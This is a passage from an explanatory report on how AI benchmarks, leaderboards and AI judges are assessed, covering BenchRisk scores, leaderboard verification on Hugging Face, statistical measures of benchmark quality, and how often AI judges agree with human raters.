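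Developers can also build a benchmark's own grader into their product, a failure mode with a severity of 0.9. AILuminate uses an AI judge to decide whether answers are safe. A developer with a copy of that judge could block every answer it would mark as unsafe and get a perfect score. AILuminate gets 0.7 points for keeping the judge private. WinoGrande gets 0.8 because it marks answers against a fixed key, which no developer would have a legitimate reason to put in a product.

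BenchRisk adds up a benchmark's points in each of five dimensions and rescales each total so that 0 means no mitigation and 100 means the benchmark has removed all known risk. Longevity is whether the benchmark will stay useful, and comprehensiveness is whether it covers what it claims to cover. Correctness is roughly freedom from bias, and consistency is roughly freedom from random variation. Intelligibility is whether users will understand the results. The table shows six of the 26 benchmarks.

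| Benchmark | Mean | Lowest | Longevity | Comprehensiveness | Correctness | Intelligibility | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 74 | 51 | 75 | 51 | 77 | 86 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI, private | 61 | 44 | 52 | 44 | 76 | 69 | 62 |
| WinoGrande | 51 | 4 | 4 | 33 | 68 | 65 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI, public | 49 | 9 | 9 | 44 | 69 | 63 | 62 |
| MMLU | 40 | 11 | 11 | 50 | 36 | 39 | 62 |
| GSM8K | 31 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 41 | 34 | 60 |

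Ranking benchmarks by their mean score can give very different results from ranking them by their lowest score. WinoGrande has the third-highest mean of the 26 benchmarks but is joint 18th by lowest score. The lowest score seems the better guide for a safety decision, where one serious weakness may be enough to mislead, while the mean suits someone who can work around a known weakness.

The two versions of ARC-AGI show how much BenchRisk rewards secrecy. Keeping the test private is worth 43 points for longevity, which accounts for most of the 12-point gap between their mean scores. BetterBench does nearly the opposite, giving credit for making test data accessible. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two systems' scores. They think this is because the systems have different purposes, with BetterBench serving researchers who need to replicate and build on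 each other's work and BenchRisk serving people deciding whether to rely on a model. Publishing the test questions helps the first group, but after a year or two of contamination, the benchmark's results may mislead the second.

It is unclear how far to trust BenchRisk's numbers, because the severities and the value of each mitigation are estimates. To test consistency, five of its authors scored one benchmark separately. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, and a version of kappa for more than two raters showed only moderate agreement (0.53). The published scores should be somewhat more reliable, because two reviewers had to agree on each one.

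There is little evidence yet that a high score predicts fewer wrong decisions. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity with how quickly models overtook human performance, and the private ARC-AGI lasted longest. But they had only seven benchmarks to compare and drew no conclusion.

AILuminate's first place also deserves some caution, because at least one BenchRisk author helped create it. The paper discloses this, along with two other benchmarks that share an author with BenchRisk. Those two have mean scores of only 49 and 41, so deliberate favouritism seems unlikely. But people who have built a benchmark for business decisions may, without intending to, write criteria that such a benchmark meets.

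McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark makers score their own benchmarks without having to provide evidence. They reason that makers know details outsiders can't see, and that research papers also rely on their authors' word. Both points are fair, but self-scoring would give the most influence to the makers, who have the most to gain from the results.

### How leaderboards are run

Checklists and BenchRisk mostly examine benchmarks. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations*, studied the leaderboards built on them. They collected up to 1,045 leaderboards from sources such as GitHub and Hugging Face, read the documentation, and contacted operators to learn how they worked. They found five typical ways of running a leaderboard and eight kinds of "smell", a programmers' term for a visible sign of a possible underlying problem.

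They call for a systematic way to compare leaderboards, and for each leaderboard to document a bill of materials, like a manufacturer's parts list. A list of the exact versions of each model, dataset and piece of evaluation code would settle many ordinary disputes. Arena's readers would have known from such a list that Meta had entered a different Llama 4 from the one it released. On SWE-bench, it would help buyers separate a model's contribution from that of its scaffold.

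A well-run leaderboard can still measure the wrong thing, so this standard can't replace the others. Its advantage is that an outsider can often check a version number or notice a missing file without knowing anything about medicine or programming.

### Where each score came from

Many leaderboards don't run any tests and only collect scores that developers report. In October 2026, VIDRAFT checked 1,108 results from 102 organisations on 44 official Hugging Face leaderboards, including all 44 first places. It found that none were marked as verified, as Blanco (2026) reported in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*.

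Hugging Face builds these tables from score files stored alongside each model. Usually the model's maker writes the file, though anyone can propose one. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* defines the "verified" field as whether someone has independently verified the result. Blanco explains that, in practice, the field requires a cryptographic token, which Hugging Face generates only when the evaluation runs on its own computing service with the program inspect-ai.

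An unverified score may therefore still be correct. A university could repeat an evaluation carefully on its own computers and still not get the mark. The mark only confirms that the evaluation took place, so it wouldn't rule out contamination or a faulty answer key. As long as no entry has the mark, it can't help readers choose between entries.

That leaves the optional notes field, where a developer can explain how it obtained a score. Developers had left it blank for 16 of the 44 first-place entries. These details can matter. The leaderboard showed VIDRAFT's own score on AIME 2026, a mathematics test, as 100, but the model had answered each question 16 times and was graded on its most common answer. Its average accuracy was 98.75. The nearest rival scored 97.70, so if that figure is a plain average, less than half of VIDRAFT's 2.3-point lead reflects a difference between the models.

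VIDRAFT has an obvious interest here, because models under its FINAL-Bench name ranked first on 11 of the 44 leaderboards. It counted its own entries among the unverified ones and acknowledged that some of its leads were tiny. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, it led by 0.12 points, with an estimated standard error of 0.42. But focusing on the notes field makes VIDRAFT look good, because all 11 of its first-place entries had notes, compared with 17 of the other 33.

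The conflict of interest barely weakens the main finding, since Hugging Face publishes the data and anyone can repeat the count. It would matter more if VIDRAFT were judging quality, because the company has a stake at almost every level. Besides producing models and audits, it runs its own leaderboard of drug-property predictions, made up of 21 tables (VIDRAFT, 2026).

ALL Bench gives more detail about where its scores come from, labelling each one as cross-verified, single-source or self-reported. This is more informative than a mark that nobody has earned. According to a post promoting it, on the same activity page as the announcement of the *Leaderboard of Leaderboards*, this checking corrected Claude Opus 4.6's listed score on one test from 37.6% to 68.8%. But the work of people who check leaderboards needs checking too. The same post wrongly applies OpenAI's 59.4% rate of faulty tasks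 to all of SWE-bench Verified, when the rate covers only the difficult tasks that OpenAI reviewed.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in this field because the people who know most about evaluating models tend to build models or benchmarks. In *JEV Ecosystems*, a post about tools that verify AI answers, mayafree complains that every vendor publishes a benchmark and wins it, then compares 13 systems on the same 2,018 items. Eight did worse than a simple baseline that looked only at an answer's length and formatting. Publishing the scores, labels and grading code, as mayafree did, at least lets others check the result without trusting whoever ran the test.

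### A precedent from university rankings

Universities faced a similar problem earlier. Commercial and academic publishers ranked them, and the rankings affected funding and student recruitment, but nobody ranked the publishers. A working group of INORMS, an international network of research management societies, set out to do so. *Developing a Method for Evaluating Global University Rankings* (Gadd, Holmes and Shearer, 2021) describes the work.

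The group asked the research community what a fair ranking would look like and sorted the answers into four categories: good governance, transparency, measuring what matters, and rigour. Expert reviewers then assessed six major rankings against these criteria, and all six fell short. They did best on transparency and worst on measuring what matters to the universities they ranked. The Leiden Ranking, produced by a university research centre, came closest to meeting the criteria, while the rankings from Times Higher Education and US News scored poorly throughout.

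INORMS also invited the rankers to assess themselves, and only Leiden accepted. This low uptake is a concern for BenchRisk, which plans to rely on self-scoring, because the makers who volunteer may be those whose benchmarks would have scored well anyway. The INORMS exercise also shows that a rating can go ahead without its subjects' cooperation if enough evidence is public.

The method also took its criteria from a broad consultation rather than from one competitor, a strength that AI rankings could copy. Research managers have a stake in the results, since they work for the institutions being ranked. But their interests are spread across many universities, and it would be hard to write criteria that favoured one of the six publishers. Most of the AI efforts, by contrast, started from the views of a single team.

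### Why people use leaderboards they distrust

A ranking of leaderboards is useful only if it tells people something they need to know. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. They were five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers, mostly recruited through one Canadian university and its contacts.

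The main finding is that researchers distrust leaderboards but still use them as a rough filter. One described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space". With hundreds of models available, using even an unreliable list is quicker than testing them all. All three who worked on language technology also felt pressure to use leaderboards because, they said, the reviewers of their papers expected comparisons with the top-ranked models. Those in other fields didn't feel this pressure.

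Sadeghi and colleagues say that all eight participants both distrusted leaderboards and used them, which seems too strong because their own tally records this for only six. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and at least one had never checked a ranking. Their distrust was probably a reaction to what they learned in the interview. The study is therefore useful evidence of the reasons people give, but weaker evidence of how common those reasons are.

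Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and most then tried the models themselves. When asked what leaderboards lacked, seven mentioned cost and five wanted separate scores for different tasks. Some also asked for confidence intervals or information about who was voting. A single grade for each leaderboard's trustworthiness would meet none of these requests.

All eight preferred arenas to fixed benchmarks, partly because they found votes on real questions easier to understand than a percentage on MMLU. But an arena could do well on BenchRisk's intelligibility dimension and still be unreliable, for example if its first place depends on two votes.

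### One list or many

These requests point to a basic objection to any overall ranking of leaderboards. Someone has to decide how much each request counts, and the finished list doesn't show that anyone made that decision.

The usual reply is to publish the separate scores and let readers set the weights. U-Multirank, one of the six university rankings that INORMS assessed, already lets readers choose which indicators to compare. Readers can do the same with BenchRisk by hand. Someone who needs to compare models only this month could ignore longevity and average the other four dimensions. WinoGrande would then tie with the private version of ARC-AGI at 63, instead of trailing it by ten points, and AILuminate would still come first.

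This answers much of the objection, but weights apply only to what someone has measured. None of BenchRisk's five dimensions covers the cost of using a model, and no weighting of likes would reveal a faulty answer key. Adjustable weights also let each leaderboard's owner advertise whichever settings rank that leaderboard first. Many visitors will never change the settings, so they will still see the default order.

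## Can statistics alone tell a good benchmark from a bad one?

Checklists and risk scores depend on somebody's opinion of a benchmark. Several research groups have tried to avoid this by working only from model scores. They use a program to look for patterns in a table of how each model did on each benchmark or question. This requires no expert or AI judge, and many of the tables are public, so other people can repeat the calculations.

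### Agreement with other benchmarks

The simplest idea is that tests of the same ability should rank models in roughly the same order. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, turn this into a score. If a domain such as mathematics has n benchmarks, the ranking consistency of benchmark i is its average Kendall's tau with the others:

consistency(i) = [sum of tau(i, j) over every other benchmark j] / (n − 1)

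They treat a value above 0.7 as high and one below 0.4 as low.

Suppose four models, A to D, take three mathematics benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks test calculation and the third asks for proofs.

| Benchmark | Ranking | Tau with the other two | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.67 and 0 | 0.33 |
| Calculation 2 | A, B, D, C | 0.67 and −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Proofs | C, A, D, B | 0 and −0.33 | −0.17 |

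The proof benchmark has the lowest consistency, at −0.17. It may be a bad benchmark, for example because its answer key is full of mistakes, or it may be the only one of the three that measures whether a model can write a proof. The score would be the same either way, so someone has to read the questions to find out which it is.

The score also depends on which other benchmarks exist. If someone released a near-copy of Calculation 1 that ranked the models in the same order, Calculation 1's consistency would rise from 0.33 to 0.56 without any change to its questions.

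Qian and colleagues ran 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks, five in each of three domains. Thirteen of the benchmarks had a consistency of at least 0.70. AIME 2024 had the lowest, at 0.52, but still came first in their overall quality score because it did so well on their other two measures. It has only 30 questions, so its low consistency may be partly noise. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to evaluate benchmarks is circular, which is one reason they added measures that need no reference benchmark.

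### Separating strong models from weak ones

The second measure in *Benchmark²* is discriminability, or how widely a benchmark spreads the models out:

discriminability = (standard deviation of scores / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

Dividing by the mean favours hard benchmarks. A standard deviation of 10 points contributes 0.5 if the mean score is 20, but 0.125 if it is 80. AIME 2024, where scores ran from 0% to 53%, got 0.74, while ARC, a set of science questions with scores from 56% to 95%, got 0.11. A benchmark with a wide spread can also still fail to separate the leaders, as the statistical ties at the top of SWE-bench Verified show.

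The third measure, capability alignment, looks for questions that a smaller model answers correctly and a larger model from the same family gets wrong. Qian and colleagues call each such case an inversion, and calculate

alignment = e^(−12 × inversion rate)

so that a benchmark without inversions scores 1. SIQA, a multiple-choice test of social reasoning, scored 0.23, which implies inversions in about 12% of comparisons. For AIME the figure was about 1%. Some of this gap probably comes from guessing. A weak model can easily guess a multiple-choice answer, but AIME's answers are whole numbers up to 999. The measure also assumes that larger models are better, so a sound test of something they do worse would look faulty.

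Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, use a similar idea to find suspicious questions. They rank six models by overall performance, ask each one every question 20 times, and flag a question if weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, this flagged 3.8% of questions when all the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.1% when they came from several families. The method was the same both times, so the flag rate depends on the choice of models. Some flagged questions had faulty content or scoring, but someone has to read a flagged question to tell whether it is faulty.

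Qian and colleagues weight consistency and discriminability at 30% each in the overall score, and alignment at 40%. AIME 2024 scored highest, at 0.79, and SIQA lowest, at 0.40. The researchers also used discriminability and alignment to select about 35% of the questions. The shortened benchmarks ranked models almost as the full ones did, with a tau of 0.93, but a random selection gave 0.91. Stability across repeated samples improved more clearly, from 0.59 to 0.69. This gain is less impressive because the selection favoured questions on which larger models beat smaller ones, and such questions tend to give a steady order.

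Other formulas rank different benchmarks first. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) combines discriminability, how much room models have left to improve, and how widely people use the benchmark. Its top-ranked benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects.

### Which models, and agreement with what?

Researchers often defend a new benchmark by showing that it agrees with an established one. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues call this benchmark agreement testing in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024). They studied more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and found that the results of these tests depend heavily on choices that researchers seldom justify.

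One choice is which benchmark to use as the reference. The second version of Alpaca, which tests how well models follow instructions, is supposed to measure similar abilities to Arena and MT-bench. Its tau was 0.82 with Arena but only 0.57 with MT-bench, and a researcher could truthfully report either figure.

The choice of models matters as much. The tau between Arena and MT-bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models were included. Agreement was higher when the models varied widely in ability than when they were close in rank. Benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three, so high overall agreement is little help to someone choosing between the leading models.

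Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models and combining several reference benchmarks into one. They also advise against a fixed threshold for "high" agreement, partly because Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, was about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau on the same data. Instead, they recommend checking whether a benchmark agrees with the reference about as well as other benchmarks do. Together these steps cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

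Their software, BenchBench, applies these rules, and its leaderboard ranks benchmarks by how closely they agree with references the user selects. This makes measurements of agreement more repeatable, but a high rank means little if the references are poor.

### How many different things does a benchmark measure?

If two benchmarks agree almost perfectly, one of them may be unnecessary. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how much independent information a benchmark provides. They take a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, containing 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and subtract each task's average pass rate so that difficulty alone doesn't count. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the remaining differences between models into independent patterns, or axes. If the axes account for shares p1, p2, p3 and so on of the variation, then

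effective dimension = 1 / (p1² + p2² + p3² + …)

The result is 1 if one axis accounts for everything, and 4 if four axes have equal shares. Three axes with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5, because the two small ones add little.

The table shows three of the 22 benchmarks that Sha and Zhao analysed. The last column gives the values recalculated on random samples of 300 tasks and 50 models, because larger sets of tasks and models tend to give larger values.

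| Benchmark | What it tests | Effective dimension | With equal-sized samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Practical programming | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| BFCL | Use of software functions | 1.5 | 1.5 |

BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, has 20 task categories, but a single axis accounts for 81% of the variation between models. Its simple tasks in Python, Java and JavaScript, for instance, rank models similarly. BigCodeBench, which is presented as a test of one thing, has by far the highest value on this measure.

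An effective dimension of 29 doesn't mean BigCodeBench measures 29 skills. With ten models instead of 153, the figure falls to 7, because the calculation can detect a skill only if the models differ in it. Chance also inflates the figure. When Sha and Zhao shuffled the results to destroy any real structure, only eight of BigCodeBench's axes were stronger than those in the shuffled data. When they split the models into random halves, only the first axis reappeared reliably, and the second was marginal. They therefore treat effective dimension as an upper limit.

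Effective dimension is also a poor measure of quality. The formula would give a table of BigCodeBench's size filled with random results an effective dimension of about 135, so a benchmark with random errors in its answer key could appear broader than a sound one. A low value is fine for a test of a single skill, such as the mathematics benchmark MATH, which scores 1.3.

A low effective dimension is more of a problem for a leaderboard that averages several benchmarks to measure general ability. The second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard averaged six benchmarks whose effective dimension was only 1.7. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same information twice. When Sha and Zhao gave the six benchmarks random weights, the leader changed in 38% of trials. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st out of 4,576 on MATH.

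Even the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks can depend on which models are included. MATH and the reasoning test MuSR had a correlation of −0.64 in a selected group of 188 models, but about +0.5 across all 4,576. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, and the full population has a different mix of sizes from the selected group.

### Why diverse suites give unstable rankings

Adding tasks that rank models differently reduces redundancy, but it also makes the overall ranking less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a suite of tasks to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that the order of two candidates should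 not depend on whether a third is running.

Leaderboards that rank models by their share of wins can break this condition. In an example from the paper, nine tasks rank three models:

- Four tasks rank them A, B, C.
- Three tasks rank them B, C, A.
- Two tasks rank them C, A, B.

Across all pairwise comparisons on every task, A and B have ten wins each and C has seven. Adding a model D that places just below B on every task gives B nine more wins and A only six more. B then leads A by 19 to 16, even though the order of A, B and C on each task hasn't changed. (The paper mistakenly prints 17 for A, but B leads either way.)

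Many suites average scores instead of counting wins, so adding a model can't reorder the others. For these suites, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, which in effect gives the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of these changes that would most disrupt the overall ranking.

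The more the tasks in a suite disagreed, the more its ranking could change. The correlation between disagreement and sensitivity was 0.96 for suites that average scores and 0.61 for those that count wins. The worst case reversed 11% of model pairs in GLUE, an older language test whose tasks resemble one another, and 54% in the first Open LLM Leaderboard, which had more varied tasks. Ordinary changes would reverse fewer pairs.

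The reason is that when tasks agree, almost any weighting gives the same order, but when they disagree, the weights decide it. An unstable overall ranking is therefore no proof that a suite's tasks are bad. It may be a reason to publish a ranking for each task and leave out the overall one. (Zhang and Hardt's software, which Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024) describes, shares its name with the package by Perlitz and colleagues but measures diversity and sensitivity instead of agreement.)

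### Do the labels mean anything?

Psychologists have long used two checks on whether a test measures what its name suggests. Tests of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) adapted both checks for AI, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks.

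They gave each benchmark a broad label, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, based on what its makers said it measured. They then cut the set to 48 by dropping four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one and four whose rankings differed widely from those in HELM, an established collection of results. Those differences probably came from the prompts' instructions for formatting answers.

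Capability benchmarks with the same label usually agreed with each other, but often no more than they agreed with benchmarks that had different labels. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as much as with each other. Summarization was the exception. A high "reasoning" score may therefore indicate little beyond a model's general ability.

Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those labelled bias, refusal or safety detection often agreed weakly with others of the same label, and some pairs were negatively correlated. A buyer could therefore draw contradictory conclusions from two "bias" benchmarks. Desai and colleagues caution that the benchmarks may still be well made, because a word like "bias" can cover several different problems.

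How closely benchmarks resembled one another often depended more on how they scored answers than on their labels. In a regression that included both, sharing a scoring format had about twice the effect of sharing a label (0.28 against 0.14). Benchmarks that used AI judges were especially similar, perhaps because they all ask for free-form writing or because their judges share errors.

The study also raised doubts about BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Indeed, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the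 only bias result for a new model.

Unlike a simple agreement score, these comparisons can show that a benchmark agrees with the wrong things. But the labels are broad, and the analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability, which could make quite different capability tests agree.

### Predicting withheld votes

Another way to test a ranking is to see whether it predicts results that weren't used to make it. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan tested four rating methods this way in *Ranking Unraveled*. They calculated ratings from 75% of 244,978 Arena votes and used those ratings to predict the winners in the other 25%. They repeated the test on SLAM, a smaller dataset in which 11 models had nearly equal numbers of comparisons.

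Prediction scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. For groups of three models in which A usually beat B and B usually beat C, the last column gives the share that the final ranking kept in that order.

| Method | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM | Order kept, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 68% |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 | 57% |
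| Bradley–Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 | 77% |
| Markov chain | 0.77 | 0.88 | 51% |

The methods almost tied on SLAM, so the differences on Arena probably come from its uneven data, where some models had about 950 comparisons and others had more than 30,000. Bradley–Terry, the method Arena uses, predicted less accurately than Elo but kept more groups in order. It tended to overrate models with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which won 12,288 times and lost 3,979.

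Elo's lead depends on carefully tuning how far each result moves a rating. Michigan Engineering's own summary, *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, favours Glicko for uneven comparisons. Glicko also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The summary suggests Bradley–Terry for large, balanced datasets, since it has no settings to tune.

This test, unlike agreement between benchmarks, compares a ranking with results that weren't used to produce it. But the withheld votes come from the same website, and probably from similar people asking similar questions, so good predictions show only that a method summarises those voters' preferences well. Predicting how models perform in actual jobs would be a much stronger test.

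### Choosing a suite in practice

Developers have begun to use these statistics to decide which benchmarks to report. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on a new language model from November, describes how InfiX AI cut 44 candidate benchmarks to 23. The company first counted how many of 24 other model reports included each benchmark, because readers want scores they can compare. It then considered how much scores fluctuated late in training, whether two halves of a benchmark gave similar results, and how many pairs of models the benchmark could separate.

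When benchmarks in the same domain had a rank correlation above 0.6, the company treated them as redundant and kept only one. *Benchmark²* would count similar agreement in their favour. Each approach suits a different purpose. Agreement is reassuring when a benchmark is meant as a cheap substitute for an established test, but it is wasteful in a suite meant to cover many abilities.

InfiX AI compared its suite with 5,000 random selections of the same size. Its suite could separate 74.6% of model pairs, against an average of 71.8% for the random ones, and had less redundancy (0.35 against 0.38). These gains are modest, and on every measure except popularity the suite fell within the middle 90% of random selections. It scored better on every measure of quality than a suite chosen by popularity alone.

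The company also kept four benchmarks that failed its own quality standard, including GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, because readers would expect to see them. *InfiX-V1* sensibly warns against reading much into small differences on these four. But the company was choosing the tests for its own model, which came second of eight with an average of 80.59, just ahead of a rival at 80.24. A different reasonable selection might have put the rival ahead.

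### What agreement leaves out

Agreement between benchmarks about which models are better supports their validity only if there is an independent reason to believe the consensus is right. Benchmarks can also agree because developers trained their models on all of them, or because the benchmarks share a scoring format.

To show that a benchmark is valid, its makers first need to define the ability they want to measure. The questions have to cover that ability, the answer key has to be correct, and scores have to correlate with performance outside the test. Statistics can be used to check that correlation if somebody has collected the outside results. They can also help find suspicious questions, but someone has to read a question to decide whether it is relevant and its answer is correct.

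## How do AI judges work, and how often do they agree with people?

AI judges are appealing largely because they cost little. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) collected about 60,000 verdicts from five AI judges for roughly $157, or about a quarter of a cent each. Their study is a convenient example of how AI judging works because they published their full prompt and every comparison also has a human vote.

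### One judgment, step by step

Han and Kim's main results come from 4,000 Arena battles among nine models. The procedure was as follows:

1. A program puts the request and both answers into a prompt. It labels the answers A and B and leaves out the names of the models that wrote them.
2. The prompt tells the judge to act as an impartial evaluator and asks which answer better serves the user's request.
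3. The judge writes a justification of up to three sentences and ends with a verdict of A, B or tie in a fixed format, which a program can read.
4. The program swaps the two answers and asks again, because their order can affect the verdict. A model wins only if the judge picks it both times. Any other result is a tie.
5. The Bradley–Terry calculation turns the results into a ranking, with each tie counting as half a win for both models.

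The fourth step matters a good deal. Depending on the judge, the two verdicts failed to match in 11% to 22% of battles.

This prompt doesn't define what makes one answer better than another. Other prompts include a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should contain. A judge can also write its own reference answer before comparing the two answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested such a prompt with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accuracy was 57%, compared with 51% for a simple prompt that asked only for a preference. The longer prompt also asked for an analysis of both answers, so the reference answer may not explain all of the improvement.

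### Scores, pairs, rubrics and panels

Scoring answers one at a time takes far fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges to rank 63 models on 500 prompts, which takes 31,500 judgments if the judge scores each answer once. Comparing every pair of models on every prompt would take 976,500, or twice that if the judge also sees each pair in the opposite order. A common shortcut is to compare each model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor, which brings the number back to about 31,500.

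Gera and colleagues found that scores worked better than anchors. Judges that gave a mark from 0 to 100, or chose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", generally produced rankings closer to Arena's, with the exception of GPT-4o. This contradicts the usual advice to ask for comparisons, although the study didn't test comparisons between every pair. Judges also tend to give the same few scores, so many answers tie.

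Pairwise comparison works well for answers of similar quality, because the judge sees them side by side. But it can't show whether either answer is good enough to use.

A rubric replaces one large judgment with many small ones. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, had experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for errors. The judge decides whether a report meets it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and then

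score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a report fully meets a criterion worth 5, partly meets one worth 3, misses one worth 2, and makes an error worth −4. Its score is (5 + 1.5 + 0 − 4) / 10, or 25%. Without the error it would be 65%. The separate verdicts show the report's author where it lost points, which a single overall mark would not.

Scores from different rubrics may not mean the same thing. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) also uses weighted criteria to mark advice on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, but it awards points for avoiding errors instead of deducting points for making them. The factual criteria for one sample question, about the anonymous browsing network Tor, offer 13 points for correct statements and 8 for avoiding false ones, so a blank answer would earn 8 of the 21 points, or 38%.

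Rubrics also take a lot of human work. Sharma and colleagues' benchmark took more than 2,800 hours. When they asked a language model to expand the criteria, agreement between AI judges and experts fell by 15 to 22 points. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by 1 to 4 points.

Panels combine the verdicts of several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. In Han and Kim's study, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where each of them picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Some of the excess may come from eccentric votes that any sensible judge would dispute, so it doesn't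 prove that the judges shared a fault.

A panel of AI judges does not have to decide by majority. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines panels that accept database code only if every judge approves it. This rule makes sense where accepting bad code would be worse than rejecting good code. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) instead accounts for systematic differences between 20 judges when it calculates the ranking.

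AI judges may need to do more than read software to evaluate it well. In November 2026, Arena described a method in which an AI agent judges an application by using it, and reported that this improved evaluation.

### What the agreement figures measure

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made AI judging popular in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-bench and Chatbot Arena*. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time in open-ended chat, about as often as people agreed with one another. That result applied to a strong model and one kind of conversation. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that it doesn't show smaller models running on local computers are equally reliable.

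More recent studies have tested harder tasks and used other measures. Sharma and colleagues compared three AI judges with nine experts on 303 long research reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a judge can't do well just by repeating the most common verdict. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 when the only verdicts were yes and no, and 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was possible.

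Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity. That is probably true, but some of the drop comes from having a third option. If all verdicts are equally common, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three.

Meiklejohn and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between their AI judge's scores and experts' scores. The correlation was 0.96 for factual criteria and 0.78 for delivery criteria such as tone and relevance. They had revised the judge's prompt, checking it on random subsets of the questions, until the correlation stopped improving, so it may be somewhat lower on new questions.

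HelpBench's 0.85 doesn't show that its judge is better than the one with 0.76, because correlation and macro F1 measure different things. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that gave every answer exactly 20 points too many would still have a perfect correlation of 1. Macro F1 measures whether individual verdicts match. A judge could get many verdicts wrong and still produce accurate totals if its generous and harsh mistakes cancelled out.

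The same judge can look much worse when measured by kappa. Han and Kim's five judges had kappas of only 0.05 to 0.30 with Arena's voters. But the researchers had excluded battles that voters called ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. For the best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to agreement on about 60% of battles, or 70% of those in which it picked a winner.

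### How often people agree with one another

Even a perfect judge can't agree with everyone. Suppose that, for every pair of answers, 80% of people prefer one and 20% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 80% of the time, which is the highest score possible, so the natural comparison for a judge's score is how often people agree with each other, rather than 100%.

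Studies don't always clearly report how often people agree with each other. Sharma and colleagues say only that their AI judges were at least 12 to 17 points below the best human agreement. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare 23 pairs of answers. On average, any two of them agreed on the better answer 62.1% of the time. The researchers had chosen 21 of the pairs because AI judges disagreed about them, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary pairs.

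Cao and colleagues also investigated why judges disagree. They had 21 AI judges pick the better answer in 50,013 pairs and separately compare the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans because they gave different weights to the same differences. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight rated the first more insightful.

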